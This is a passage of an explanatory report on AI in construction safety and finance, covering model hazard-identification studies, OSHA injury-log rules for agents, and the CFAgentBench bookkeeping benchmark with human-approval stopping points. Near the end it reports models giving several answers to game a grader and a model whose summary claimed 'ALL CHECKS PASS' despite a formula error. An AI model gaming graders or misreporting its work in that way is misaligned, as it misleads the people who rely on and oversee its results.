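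A small comparison with people had more mixed results. In *Reliability Of Human Point Of Work Risk Assessment vs Artificial Intelligence*, Lawani, Hare and colleagues (2026) asked 25 postgraduate construction students and ChatGPT to write a risk assessment from the same task description. The students identified 21 types of hazard, including ten that ChatGPT missed. ChatGPT identified 20, including nine that the students missed. These counts don't reflect how serious each hazard is, but Hare, in *Exploring AI in Construction Health and Safety*, describes what appears to be the same comparison and writes that the AI missed some key risks.

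People also miss many hazards. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Sahraoui, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 57 percent of hazards on construction sites go unnoticed. *AI*, an article from NEBOSH, a British body that sets safety qualifications, includes the argument that AI often points out risks people would otherwise miss. The nine extra hazards in the student comparison support that argument.

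A system with more documents and a larger model can still miss hazards. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of several agents built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. It uses GPT-4o and searches more than 65,000 records of incidents and lessons learned. GPT-4, rather than a person, rated 20 of its reports. They averaged 5.0 out of 5 for accuracy but 3.0 for completeness, because they missed some risks specific to a facility. GPT-4 could also have missed hazards.

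The researchers' search results suggest one reason for incomplete reports. On five test work plans, 92 percent of the top five documents were relevant, but those documents made up only 24 percent of the relevant ones the researchers had identified. A short list can't hold much more when there are many relevant documents, so it may include only relevant documents and still leave out an important incident.

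Wu and colleagues used the strongest models of any of these studies. They tested nine, including GPT-5.5, on one kind of car fault, in which the car accelerates when it shouldn't. The models were nearly perfect at naming who was at risk, but the best score for reproducing the expert's chain of events for the particular road and traffic was 0.20 out of 1. In one example, the model described a car running into the vehicle ahead but left out that the two were 33 metres apart, which affects whether the driver can brake in time.

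Asking the models to write out their reasoning generally didn't help. When they wrote it out, the share of hazardous cases that they wrongly put in the class with no special safety requirements rose from 14.9 to 41.0 percent. These cases involved cars rather than construction sites, and newer models have since come out, but the result is evidence against assuming that more reasoning would have fixed the trench bulletin.

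Only Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tests combined hazards directly. He gave five models sets of air-quality and other readings, with the limit for each. The models almost always recognised when one reading was over its limit, but they usually called the place safe when several readings were high and each was below its limit.

This looks like the trench problem, but the evidence is weak. The models are older, and one is another 8-billion-parameter Llama. Iqbal's scoring was strict, and his limit for carbon monoxide doesn't match the standard he cites. His method of adding up exposures is meant for substances that affect the body in similar ways, which the gases and dust in his mixtures may not do. DeepSeek also did much better than the other models at recommending a suitable action.

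Even when a model identifies a hazard, its remedy may be weak. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) examines whether models can carry out HAZOP, a formal method for working out what happens when an industrial process deviates from its design. Only 19 to 37 percent of the models' scenarios made sense, and most of the safeguards were procedures. LM-DSB also relied on procedures when it advised following established ones. Moving the heater outside or replacing it with an electric one would protect the trench crew better.

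These studies don't show that stronger models have closed the gap, and none tested a current model on the trench scenario with the heater included. They suggest two cheaper remedies. One is to specify what the model should look for. In *OOD-MMSafe* (2026), a test with images of hidden dangers, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recognise the hazard in 29.7 percent of cases. Gemma 3-12B, which is not much larger than LM-DSB's model, failed in only 2.9 percent when its instructions included safety policies for each category of danger. A line in the planner's instructions such as "list everything that burns fuel near an enclosed space" might have been enough in the trench case, although a checklist covers only the dangers its author thought of.

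The other remedy is to search records of past accidents as well as manuals. Smetana, Neece and Khazanovich (2026), in *AISA*, propose this for highway work. Pennsylvania's manual of job safety analyses covers 47 maintenance activities, but they report that a substantial share of accidents happened during activities missing from it, such as milling. An accident report can also contain a connection found in no manual. If a heater in a trench has poisoned someone before, the trench, the heater and the gas appear together in the report, and a search about trenches in winter might find it. The search worked best for activities with distinctive vocabulary, so a report that mentions only "fumes" might not turn up.

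The student comparison also suggests that safety managers can use the drafts better by listing the day's hazards before reading them. Together, the students and ChatGPT found 30 types of hazard, nine more than the students alone. A manager who makes a list first can benefit from the model's list without depending on it. A list made after reading the draft is less useful because the draft will already have influenced it.

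## Updating an injury log under US law

When a carpenter in the United States cuts her hand at work, her employer has to decide whether the injury belongs in its injury log, which is separate from the project's daily log and has its own legal rules. The decision often depends on facts that aren't in the project's files, such as how a clinic closed the wound, so an agent that works only from those files can omit an injury that should be recorded.

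OSHA enforces the rules on injury records, which are in Part 1904 of Title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They require three forms, according to *Forms* in the eCFR, the federal government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations. The OSHA 300 Log describes each case in one or two lines, the 301 Incident Report holds the details, and the 300-A summarises the year. The employer must complete the log entry and the incident report within seven calendar days of learning of a recordable injury. It may keep the forms on a computer that can produce equivalent forms when needed.

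A company that had ten or fewer employees throughout the previous year generally doesn't have to keep an injury log, according to OSHA's *29 CFR Part 1904*, but it must still report the most serious injuries to OSHA.

### Work-related, new and serious enough

Under OSHA's *Recording criteria*, an employer must record an injury that is work-related, is a new case and meets at least one criterion for seriousness.

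An injury is work-related if something in the work environment caused it, contributed to it or significantly aggravated an earlier condition. OSHA's *Determination of work-relatedness* presumes this for anything that happens in the work environment, with a short list of exceptions. If a carpenter cuts her hand on the site's table saw, the injury is clearly work-related. If she cut it slicing her own lunch, the exception for preparing food would apply, and the injury would stay out of the log even if she needed stitches. An agent can't tell which of these happened if its only record is "cut hand on site, 12:15".

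A case is new if the worker has never had a recorded injury of the same type to the same part of the body. According to the University of Wisconsin System's *Determination of new cases*, it is also new if the worker had such an injury, recovered completely, and then something at work brought the symptoms back. If a carpenter's cut reopens two days later, it is the same case, and the employer updates the existing entry.

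For seriousness, any one of the outcomes in eCFR's *General recording criteria* is enough:

- the worker's death
- time off work after the day of the injury
- limits on the worker's usual tasks or hours, or a move to a different job
- medical treatment, as opposed to first aid
- loss of consciousness, however brief
- a significant diagnosed injury or illness, such as a cracked bone or punctured eardrum

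On a construction site, the agent also has to work out whose log to use. If a subcontractor's carpenter is injured, the firm that supervises her from day to day records the injury, whether that is the subcontractor or the general contractor, according to eCFR's *Other OSHA Injury and Illness Recordkeeping Requirements*. The firms should coordinate so that the injury appears only once. A contract won't always show who supervises her, so the agent may have to ask.

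### Stitches, strips and glue

Suppose a carpenter cuts her palm on a saw on Tuesday. A clinic closes the cut with five stitches, and she returns to her usual job on Wednesday. The superintendent writes "back at work" in the daily log.

Her employer must record the injury because stitches are medical treatment. She has no days away from work, because the count starts on the day after the injury. The employer ticks the box for people who received medical treatment and stayed at work without a restriction or transfer.

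eCFR gives a complete list of 14 kinds of first aid. It includes bandages, butterfly bandages and Steri-Strips, which are adhesive strips that hold the edges of a cut together. Sutures, staples and other closing devices count as medical treatment. It makes no difference who provides the treatment, so a surgeon who applies Steri-Strips is giving first aid. Two carpenters with identical cuts could therefore have different legal outcomes because one clinic had strips and the other used a needle.

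Using adhesive on a wound may count as medical treatment or as first aid, depending on the product. OSHA (2004) told a manufacturer that using medical glue to close a wound is medical treatment. OSHA's index of its letters lists a 2002 letter that treats liquid bandages as first aid. OSHA (2019) replied to a similar inquiry about Clozex and ZipStitch, two newer devices for closing minor cuts. An agent that finds "closed with adhesive" in a clinic's note should ask which product the clinic used and look for a letter about it.

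An agent that sees only "back at work" might reason that the carpenter missed no days and so has no recordable injury. That would check one criterion and ignore the others. Besides stitches, the same three words could conceal any of these facts:

- The doctor told her to stay at home for two days and she came in anyway. The employer must record the two recommended days as days away.
- The doctor told her not to grip tools. This counts as restricted work if gripping tools is part of a task she does at least once a week, even if she ignores the advice.
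- The doctor told her to "take it easy". The employer can ask whether she can do all her routine tasks for a full shift. If it can't get an answer, it must record restricted work.
- The clinic used strips but prescribed an antibiotic to prevent infection. The prescription is medical treatment, whether or not she collects it.

According to OSHA's *Form and Instructions for Recording Work-Related Injuries and Illnesses*, the employer also has those seven days to decide whether a case is recordable. An agent should use that time to get the missing facts from someone who has them, and it shouldn't mark a case as "not recordable" while the treatment is unknown.

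An agent can also record too many cases. A clinic visit for an X-ray, a tetanus injection and a bandage isn't recordable on those facts alone, since an X-ray is a diagnostic procedure and the other two are first aid. An agent that records every clinic visit would make the contractor's safety record look worse than it is. Owners often check that record when choosing contractors, so a contractor also has a reason to welcome an agent that leaves cases out.

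### If the hospital admits her

Suppose instead that the accident happens on a Friday afternoon, the saw also cuts a tendon, and a hospital admits the carpenter that evening for surgery. The employer must still log the injury, but must also report it to OSHA within 24 hours. eCFR's *Reporting fatalities, hospitalizations, amputations, and losses of an eye* sets the same deadline for an amputation or the loss of an eye, and an eight-hour deadline for a death. An agent that updates the log every Monday could record the injury correctly but fail to report it to OSHA on time.

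An employer must report a worker's hospital stay only if the hospital formally admits her as an in-patient for care or treatment. An overnight stay solely for observation or tests doesn't count. If a saw takes off a worker's fingertip, the employer must report an amputation, even if she lost no bone, a surgeon reattached the fingertip, and she went home the same afternoon. An agent that just searches messages for "hospital" and "overnight" could wrongly report the observation stay and miss the amputation.

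An employer has to report a hospitalisation only if it occurs within 24 hours of the accident, and a death only if it occurs within 30 days. If a worker's cut becomes infected and the hospital admits her four days after the accident, the employer must record the case in the log but doesn't need to report it urgently.

If the employer doesn't learn of the hospital admission straight away, the 24-hour reporting period starts when someone tells the employer or "any of your agent(s)". In this part of the rule, which dates from 2014, "agent" has its older legal meaning of a person or firm that acts for another. A foreman would probably count, so if the carpenter's husband texts the foreman at eight on Friday evening, the report would be due by eight on Saturday evening, before the office reopens. The rule doesn't mention software, but if the text goes to an AI agent that handles the site's messages,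 a contractor would be unwise to assume that the reporting period hasn't started.

The employer can report by phone, in person or through OSHA's online form. If the local office is closed, a voicemail, fax or email to it doesn't count. The report includes the worker's name, the time and place of the accident, a contact person and a short description. An agent could fill in most of this from the daily log, but submitting it is a committing action, so a person should first check with the hospital or the family that the admission was for treatment. The software needs a way to reach someone on weekends, because approval would come too late if the request sat in an inbox until Monday.

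An agent also needs to know which state the site is in, because some states run their own safety programmes with OSHA's approval. According to the eCFR, these states must use the federal tests for what to record, but they may have stricter rules on urgent reports.

In Great Britain, under the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013 (RIDDOR), stitches alone don't require an employer to record or report an injury. The employer must record an injury that keeps someone from their normal work for more than three consecutive days after the accident. If the absence from normal work lasts more than seven days, the employer must also report the injury to the authorities within 15 days of the accident. It must notify them without delay of deaths and certain listed injuries, including most amputations and many fractures. A cut hand usually isn't on that list, even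 if it requires a night in hospital. Knowing that the carpenter was back at her normal work would therefore almost be enough to decide her case in Britain. A contractor with sites in both countries needs to give its agents separate instructions for each.

### Correcting and certifying the log

The employer must keep the log for five years after the year it covers and correct it during that time. If the carpenter's cut becomes infected in the third week and she misses four days, the employer changes her case from medical treatment to days away. The employer counts calendar days, including any weekend on which she couldn't have worked, and can stop counting at 180. If she died from complications of surgery, the employer would cross out the less severe outcomes and check the column for death, according to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

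An agent could help keep the injury log current by comparing absences with existing cases every week. People may forget a case after the first entry, and an absence caused by an infection may be recorded on a timesheet without the person who keeps the log hearing about it. US law lets the employer either remove an outdated entry or line it out. Lining it out is better when an agent can edit the log, because a person can still see what the agent changed.

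At the end of each year, the employer must check that the log is complete and accurate, total its columns in a summary, and display the summary at the workplace from 1 February to 30 April. A company executive must certify that he or she has examined the log and reasonably believes, based on "knowledge of the process by which the information was recorded", that the summary is correct and complete. According to the eCFR, the executive must be an officer of the corporation, the owner of an unincorporated business, the most senior official at the workplace, or that official's immediate supervisor.

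If an agent helped to keep the injury log, the recordkeeping process includes which files the agent read and what it did when nobody had said what treatment the injured worker received. An executive who has never asked about this has little basis for certifying the annual summary.

Section 17(g) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act makes it a crime to knowingly make a false statement in a required record, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to six months in prison, or both. An honest error by an agent wouldn't normally count as a knowing false statement. But an executive who learns that the agent has been leaving out injuries that needed stitches, and certifies the annual summary anyway, could be at risk of prosecution. OSHA can also cite an employer for a faulty log without proving that anyone lied.

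### Who may see the names

Workers, former workers and their representatives have a right to see the log. The employer must provide a copy by the end of the next business day and leave the names in, except in privacy concern cases. In those cases, the employer writes "privacy case" instead of the name and keeps a separate confidential list of the names. Under the eCFR, privacy concern cases include injuries to intimate body parts, sexual assaults, mental illnesses, certain infections, and cuts from objects contaminated with another person's blood. If a co-worker had just bled on the saw blade, the carpenter's injury would be a privacy case, and an agent that copied her name from the daily log into the 300 Log would break the rule.

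Access to the 301 form is more limited. The carpenter can have her whole report by the end of the next business day, but a union representative can have only the section describing the case, within seven days. If the employer chooses to share the forms with someone else, such as the project's owner, it must generally remove names and other identifying details first. A contractor could accidentally break this rule by letting an agent save the log in a folder that the owner can open.

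### How accurately models classify injuries

No published test appears to measure how accurately language models decide whether an injury is recordable under OSHA's rules. The closest evidence is *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on whether an event that harmed a hospital patient was reportable under Minnesota's rules, which list 29 kinds of event. The test used 5,074 invented cases and gave each model the rules. Before answering, the model could question a second model that had the facts of the case.

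When the description contained every necessary fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 98.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.5 in 97.8 percent. The difference may mean little, because two patient-safety experts who reviewed 30 of these cases agreed with the intended answer in only 28.

In 1,362 cases, Han and colleagues withheld a fact that decided the answer, much as "back at work" leaves out the stitches. Gemini's accuracy fell to 92.4 percent, still the best result. The models needed to ask for the missing fact but didn't always do so. Gemini asked nothing in 9.4 percent of these cases, GPT-5.5 in 16.0 percent, and GPT-OSS-120B, which a firm can run on its own computers, in 77.1 percent. Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the small model behind the safety bulletins, usually asked something, but often not about the missing fact, and was right in 43.8 percent of cases.

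Another 257 cases had no clear answer under the policy, and the right response was to refer them to a person. GPT-5.5 referred 66.5 percent of them and called nearly all the rest reportable. An agent with the same tendency would add unnecessary entries to an injury log more often than it would omit required ones, at least when the rule is unclear.

Stronger models have come out since this test and may ask better questions. But someone was always available to answer in the test, whereas a superintendent may not reply until the following week or may never have known how the clinic closed the cut.

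Studies of real construction accidents have limited relevance to keeping an injury log. In *ConstructCIE* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models labelled 530 accident summaries from OSHA's investigations. The best model scored 97.9 percent for severity, on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels. But severity isn't the same as recordability, since a cut that needs five stitches may be minor and still belong in the log. The study also included only reports that explicitly described how and why the accident happened, which a superintendent's brief note may not do.

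The same model scored 13.0 percent when it had to extract the exact words describing a problem with protective equipment. It rarely invented text. About half its errors were passages that appeared in the report but weren't the evidence the experts had marked. A reviewer who sees a real quotation beside the agent's conclusion may wrongly assume that the quotation supports it.

Sahraoui reports that a model sorted OSHA accident reports into 43 scenarios with 89 percent accuracy, measured against a sample he labelled himself. His printed example describes an injury that required hospitalisation, which is far easier to classify than a cut that may or may not have needed stitches.

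Smetana and colleagues propose classifying highway incidents with a deterministic method, which gives the same result every time for the same report, instead of relying on language models alone. The method would use a federal coding system that covers the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the source and the event. The codes don't cover treatment, so a correctly coded cut could still be missing from the injury log. But the researchers also want to score how much usable safety information a report contains, and that would suit this task. A simple check could reject any injury report that doesn't mention treatment.

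A similar division of work would suit most of the recording decision. The language model would read the notes and request missing facts, and an ordinary program would compare the confirmed treatment with the 14 kinds of first aid. The phrase "back at work" in the notes wouldn't affect that comparison. A person would still have to decide cases involving a new type of wound closure or a disputed cause.

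### Which steps to give an agent

An employer that uses an agent is still responsible for recording and reporting injuries, correcting the log and giving workers access to it. It must also tell workers how to report an injury, and it must not punish them for doing so. According to the eCFR, the reporting procedure must not discourage a reasonable employee from using it. If workers can report only through a chatbot that handles English badly or keeps asking whether they were at fault, the employer may have broken that rule. An employer needs OSHA's permission before it adopts a different record-keeping system altogether.

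The regulations reserve certification for certain executives but don't otherwise specify which steps software may perform. The division below is cautious because models often fail to prompt users for missing facts.

| Stage | Agent alone | Agent drafts | A person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New injury | Gathers notes and tracks the seven-day deadline | Questions about treatment, then the 300 and 301 entries | Whether to record the case |
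| Possible urgent report | Alerts someone at any hour | The report to OSHA | Whether the facts require it, and when to send it |
| Later changes | Compares absences with existing cases and counts days | The corrected entry | Whether the correction is right |
| End of year | Totals the columns | The summary | Whether to certify it |
| Request for a copy | Tracks the deadline | A copy with the correct details removed | Whether to release it |

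If the agent decided not to record the carpenter's case, an approval step for new entries wouldn't catch it, because there would be no draft to approve. The person responsible for the log therefore needs to see every reported injury and its treatment, including injuries the agent considers first aid.

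## A benchmark of agents doing construction finance

CFAgentBench tests AI agents on keeping the books of a simulated construction company. An agent passes only if it leaves the company's records in the right state, so a correct written answer isn't enough. In June 2026, three freely downloadable models passed 45 to 67 percent of their attempts, but passed all five attempts on only 30 to 40 percent of the tasks. The strongest commercial models don't appear to have been tested on it, though on other office work they show a similar gap between passing individual attempts and passing every attempt at a task.

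Earlier tests measured knowledge. *CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025), for example, tested five models on 164 multiple-choice and true-or-false questions about reading drawings and estimating quantities. The best model, GPT-4.1, got 75 percent right. One question was about a concrete slab of 5.33 cubic yards. GPT-4.1 and two other models chose 5, the nearest whole number, but an estimator would round up. An agent that made this mistake when placing an order would leave the crew short of concrete.

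### A simulated company and its books

*CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) describes imitations of 35 programs that American contractors use, including Procore, several accounting systems, email and bank portals. Most of them hold the accounts of one invented company, and the figures match across programs except where a task requires the agent to deal with a discrepancy. Srivastava, the only author, works at Beiing Human, which has customers in this field, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but he doesn't test a product of his own.

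Before each attempt, the test software resets the programs and saves a copy of their records. The agent then does the task through tool calls, and afterwards the software lists every difference between the old and new records. The attempt fails if any change the task requires is missing or any change it forbids is present. Some tasks also require a particular fact in the agent's closing message.

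One specified task involves a $101,700 change to the scope of a job. The agent must decide whether this is a change order for the owner, which would raise both the contract value and the budget, or an internal transfer, which affects only the budget. It must then record the change as pending. The correct answer is an internal transfer, and an agent fails if it raises the contract value or approves the change. Forbidding these actions prevents an agent from passing by making every change that might be right.

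Of the 1,014 tasks, 278 lead up to a payment, a payroll release, a signature or a government filing. In these, the agent must prepare everything and then stop for a person's approval. If it goes ahead without approval, it fails the task, even if the amount is correct.

Srivastava (2026) begins *How Reliable Are AI Agents at Construction Finance Work?*, a post on the website of the Construction Financial Management Association, with the claim that the benchmark tested agents on 1,014 real tasks. That figure counts written task descriptions with their expected answers, nearly 600 of which came from discussions on a forum for construction accountants. Only 54 of them had working graders by June. Srivastava reports further down that the main results come from 40 of those 54, and the other 14 form an extension.

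The 40 tasks are also less varied than their number suggests, because they come from nine templates. The six payroll tasks, for instance, use the same instruction for six different jobs. Srivastava checked that a script performing the correct actions passes all 40 tasks and that an agent doing nothing fails them all. He gives no scores for human bookkeepers.

### One invoice in four programs

One task in the main set spans four programs. A vendor has emailed an invoice, and the agent must get it ready for approval. The correct solution that Srivastava prints has five tool calls:

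1. The agent lists the files in Box, a document store, and finds the invoice.
2. It runs text recognition on the PDF to get the invoice number, the purchase order and the amount, $14,350.
3. It looks up the job's commitments in Procore (the subcontracts and purchase orders that the contractor has signed) and confirms that the invoice matches one of them.
4. It creates a draft bill in Sage Intacct, an accounting program, under the right vendor and job.
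5. It drafts an email in Outlook that asks the project manager to approve the bill.

The agent then reports that it has drafted the bill but hasn't posted it. Posting would approve the bill for payment, so that step is left to a person. The grader finds two new items, the draft bill and the draft email, and the attempt passes. A different sequence of calls that left the same records would also pass.

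The agent can make a mistake at each lookup. Srivastava writes that the same subcontractor can appear under four IDs and three spellings across a contractor's programs, and that every company has its own table for matching cost codes between programs. An agent that picks the most similar name may prepare a bill for the wrong firm. The project manager would receive a tidy email about the bill and might approve it without opening the invoice.

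DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this task in four of its five attempts. Qwen3-235B and Qwen2.5-72B completed it once each.

### Passing once and passing five times

All three models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Each model attempted every task five times. Srivastava reports pass^1, the share of attempts that succeed, and pass^5, the share of tasks on which all five attempts succeed. The general measure is pass^k, where k is the number of attempts. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on using agents in companies, credits it to τ-bench, an earlier test of customer-service agents.

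The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. The last three columns are task counts, based on the per-task results in the paper's appendix.

| Model | pass^1 | pass^5 | Always passed | Sometimes passed | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.67 (0.51–0.79) | 0.38 (0.24–0.53) | 15 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.45 (0.31–0.60) | 0.30 (0.18–0.45) | 12 | 11 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.54 (0.38–0.68) | 0.40 (0.26–0.55) | 16 | 10 | 14 |

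DeepSeek's scores of 0.67 and 0.38 describe the same 200 attempts, so the drop doesn't mean that it got worse with repetition. It passed 133 of them, 75 on the 15 tasks it always completed and 58 on tasks it also failed at least once. Those 58 are the 43 percent of successes that Srivastava says the model loses when it has to repeat them.

If every DeepSeek attempt had the same independent 0.67 chance of success, all five attempts would succeed on about 13.5 percent of tasks (0.67^5), or five or six of the 40. DeepSeek achieved this on 15, so its successes cluster in certain tasks. The clustering is stronger for Qwen2.5, which succeeded in all five attempts on 40 percent of tasks, compared with less than 5 percent by the same calculation.

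A contractor can use this to hand over only the kinds of work that an agent always gets right. Qwen2.5 would be easier to use this way than DeepSeek, despite its lower pass^1, because it was inconsistent on only ten tasks. But five successes are too few to show that an agent is reliable, since one with an 87 percent chance of completing a task would still pass five times in a row about half the time.

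The agents repeated an identical task, while a bookkeeper gets different invoices every week, so pass^5 doesn't quite describe a weekly routine in the way Srivastava suggests. If five tasks were picked at random from the 40, DeepSeek would have only about a 13 percent chance of completing them all, because some would probably be tasks it often fails.

The confidence intervals for all three models overlap, so Srivastava declines to rank them in the paper. But in his post, he tells finance chiefs that the smaller, older Qwen2.5 outperformed the much larger Qwen3, without mentioning the overlap. The intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the calculation assumes the 40 tasks are independent when many are near-copies of each other.

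The results vary even though the models were set to choose the most probable next piece of text every time. Srivastava attributes the variation to the shared servers that ran the models. These servers process many users' requests together, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations, and a tiny change can lead a model to make a different tool call. He hasn't yet tested this explanation by running the models on his own machine.

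### Payroll checks and insurance holds

The results differ far more between kinds of work than between models. Each cell below gives pass^1 and then pass^5. The table omits two kinds of work with only one task each.

| Work | Tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check certified payroll | 6 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Record unbilled subcontract work at month-end | 6 | 0.97 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.17 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
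| Draft a pay application | 6 | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.87 / 0.50 |
| Update a job's cost forecast | 8 | 0.78 / 0.25 | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.38 / 0.00 |
| Prepare the four-program invoice | 1 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.00 |
| Hold payments to an uninsured vendor | 5 | 0.36 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Sync approved invoices | 6 | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

Certified payroll is a wage report that contractors must submit on many US government-funded jobs. The agent checks it for wages below the required rate or too many apprentices, and stops before filing it. The three models passed all 90 attempts.

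In the insurance task, a vendor's certificate of insurance has expired, and the agent must put a hold on payments to that vendor and change nothing else. Without the hold, the contractor may pay a vendor whose insurance has lapsed. A person could do this task in under five minutes. DeepSeek succeeded in 9 of 25 attempts, and the Qwen models never did.

Srivastava doesn't explain why one task was so easy and the other so hard. A possible reason is that the payroll agent mainly reads a form and reports on it, while the other agent has to find the right vendor's record and make exactly one change.

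The agents were also weak at syncing invoices, which means sending approved ones from Procore to the accounting system and skipping those already sent. Srivastava labels these tasks "cross-system" and claims in the post that every model's reliability fell to zero on work across several systems. His results don't support such a broad claim. According to a table in the paper, the sync task runs in only one program. The forecast update does use two, because the agent copies a figure from Procore into the accounts, and DeepSeek completed two of the eight forecast tasks every time. In the extension, three models attempted each task three times, and all of them always completed two of the four tasks that span several programs. The hardest were those in which the agent had to reconcile the records, enter a bill and stop before posting it.

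No model was best at everything. DeepSeek was far ahead on cost forecasts and far behind on pay applications, so a contractor that tried an agent only on pay applications would learn little about its forecasts. Srivastava advises buyers to ask vendors for a pass^5 score and separate scores for each kind of work. Procore's announcements of its commercial agents include neither.

### Ten steps at 95 percent each

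Errors can also accumulate within a single attempt. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result, it completes a ten-step task about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10). It would complete the five-call invoice about 77 percent of the time. To complete ten steps 95 percent of the time, it would have to get each one right about 99.5 percent of the time.

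This calculation differs from pass^5, which concerns repeated attempts at a whole task, but the two effects combine. Five runs of a ten-step task contain 50 steps, and if each step has a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all 50 succeed is 0.95^50, or less than 8 percent.

Real work doesn't follow the formula closely. An agent may notice that the invoice amount doesn't match the commitment and reread the PDF. Steps also differ in difficulty. The insurance hold is a short job but was among the hardest in CFAgentBench, so the number of steps can't explain most of the results there. The formula is more useful for deciding where to put an approval step. A person who checks the invoice against the commitment can stop an early mistake before it reaches the bill and the email.

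### Stopping before payment

Srivastava describes the safeguard on payments in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, an agent may call a payment tool, which records the call without executing it and returns a message that the payment is awaiting human approval. The attempt passes if the details are right. The grading code printed in the paper fails any attempt that calls such a tool. The agents' instructions contain the same rule, and the correct solution to the invoice task makes no such call.

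In a real firm, an agent that had learned the lenient rule would submit a payment and rely on other software to stop it. If nothing did, the money would go out. An agent that followed the strict rule would leave the payment as a draft. A contractor can avoid relying on either rule by giving the agent no payment tool.

Srivastava reports that no model executed a forbidden movement of money. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the simulated tools never execute anything. According to his documentation, the "executed" entry in their log is always false. He doesn't report how often the agents called these tools, which would be more informative.

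Of the 40 tasks, 26 are guarded, meaning they have such a stopping point. The three models made 390 attempts at these tasks and passed 272. If the grader worked as the printed code does, the agent left the payment, signature and filing tools alone in all 272. Some of the other 118 attempts may have failed because the agent tried to post, send or file something. This might explain part of the poor results on the insurance holds, which are guarded tasks. The agents were also instructed never to move money, with "never" in capitals, so their successes show that they can follow an explicit rule, but not what they would do without one.

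All of these results come from imitation software. Srivastava plans to use test versions of Procore, Sage Intacct and the accounting system Vista, but hasn't yet. The way the imitations present their tools can also change a score. In an earlier version, agents had to reach every tool through one general command, and one model scored near zero because it kept calling the tools by their own names instead.

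### Frontier models on office work

More capable models were available when Srivastava ran his test. He acknowledges that one of the most capable might pass every task, and estimates that running it on the whole set five times would cost about $35 to $57, or more if it writes out long reasoning. He promised results from such a model in the next release, but none seem to have appeared by November 2026.

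The closest substitute, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), covers other kinds of business. It tested 18 models on 507 tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Like the construction finance benchmark, it grades the final records and checks for unwanted changes, but each model attempted each task 20 times, and a simulated customer withholds some facts until the agent asks for them. Claude Opus 5 had a pass^1 of 66.5 percent, almost the same as DeepSeek's on construction finance, and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks on all 20 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, fell from 57.4 to 17.6 percent. The gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time therefore exists in frontier models too, although Opus 5 kept much more of its score over 20 attempts than DeepSeek did over five. Opus 5's successes must also be concentrated in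 certain tasks, since 20 independent attempts with a 66.5 percent chance of success would almost never all succeed.

Scores on professional work rose quickly during 2026. *APEX-Agents* (2026), from the company Mercor, tests agents on investment banking, consulting and legal tasks that take a professional an hour or two. In January the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0 percent of them on a single attempt. Claude Opus 5 later reached 43.5 percent, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. Mercor's *APEX newsletter* gives a top score of 82.4 percent, for Gemini 4 Argon.

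Some of that rise comes from changes to the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a September revision that cut the set to 240 tasks and made them clearer, which raised scores overall. It also reports that some models had been giving several answers to questions with only one right answer, and the grader accepted any reply that included it. Grading records avoids this problem when the accounting program has a single box for the cost code, because the agent can enter only one answer.

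Models were less consistent than their single-attempt scores suggest. After the revision, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest single-attempt score, at 68.6 percent, while GPT-6 Astra completed the largest share of tasks on all four attempts, at 56.3 percent. Bennett and colleagues found that models sometimes looked up a firm's preferences in one run but not in the next. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 searched emails and other messages in only about 15 percent of runs, although they did much better when they searched. A firm can address this cause of inconsistency by making the search a fixed step, but the rounding errors that Srivastava blames would be harder to address.

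Models with similar accuracy can differ in consistency. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), GPT-6 Astra earned full marks on all five attempts for 15 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for nine. But Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Astra would therefore suit a job that has to be right the first time, and Opus one that someone can run several times and check.

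The top agents' scores also vary with the kind of work and who runs the test. In November, the top scores on Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranged from 76.7 percent in corporate law to 95.3 percent in consulting, though it's unclear from the leaderboard whether these are complete passes or average marks. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, a separate version of the test, is 59.1 percent. Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which covers financial analysts' work, had a top score of 65.4 percent in late October. On company data tasks in *Argo-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 led overall, but GPT-6 Astra was best at forecasting and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at compliance. None of these results shows how well an agent would code a particular contractor's invoices.

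When agents fail, the work can still look finished. Li and colleagues found many failed attempts that ended normally after valid changes to the records, so the absence of error messages doesn't mean the agent did the right thing. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, includes a spreadsheet by Claude Opus 5 whose summary reads "ALL CHECKS PASS" even though its debt payment schedule contains a formula error.

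### Agents compared with building engineers

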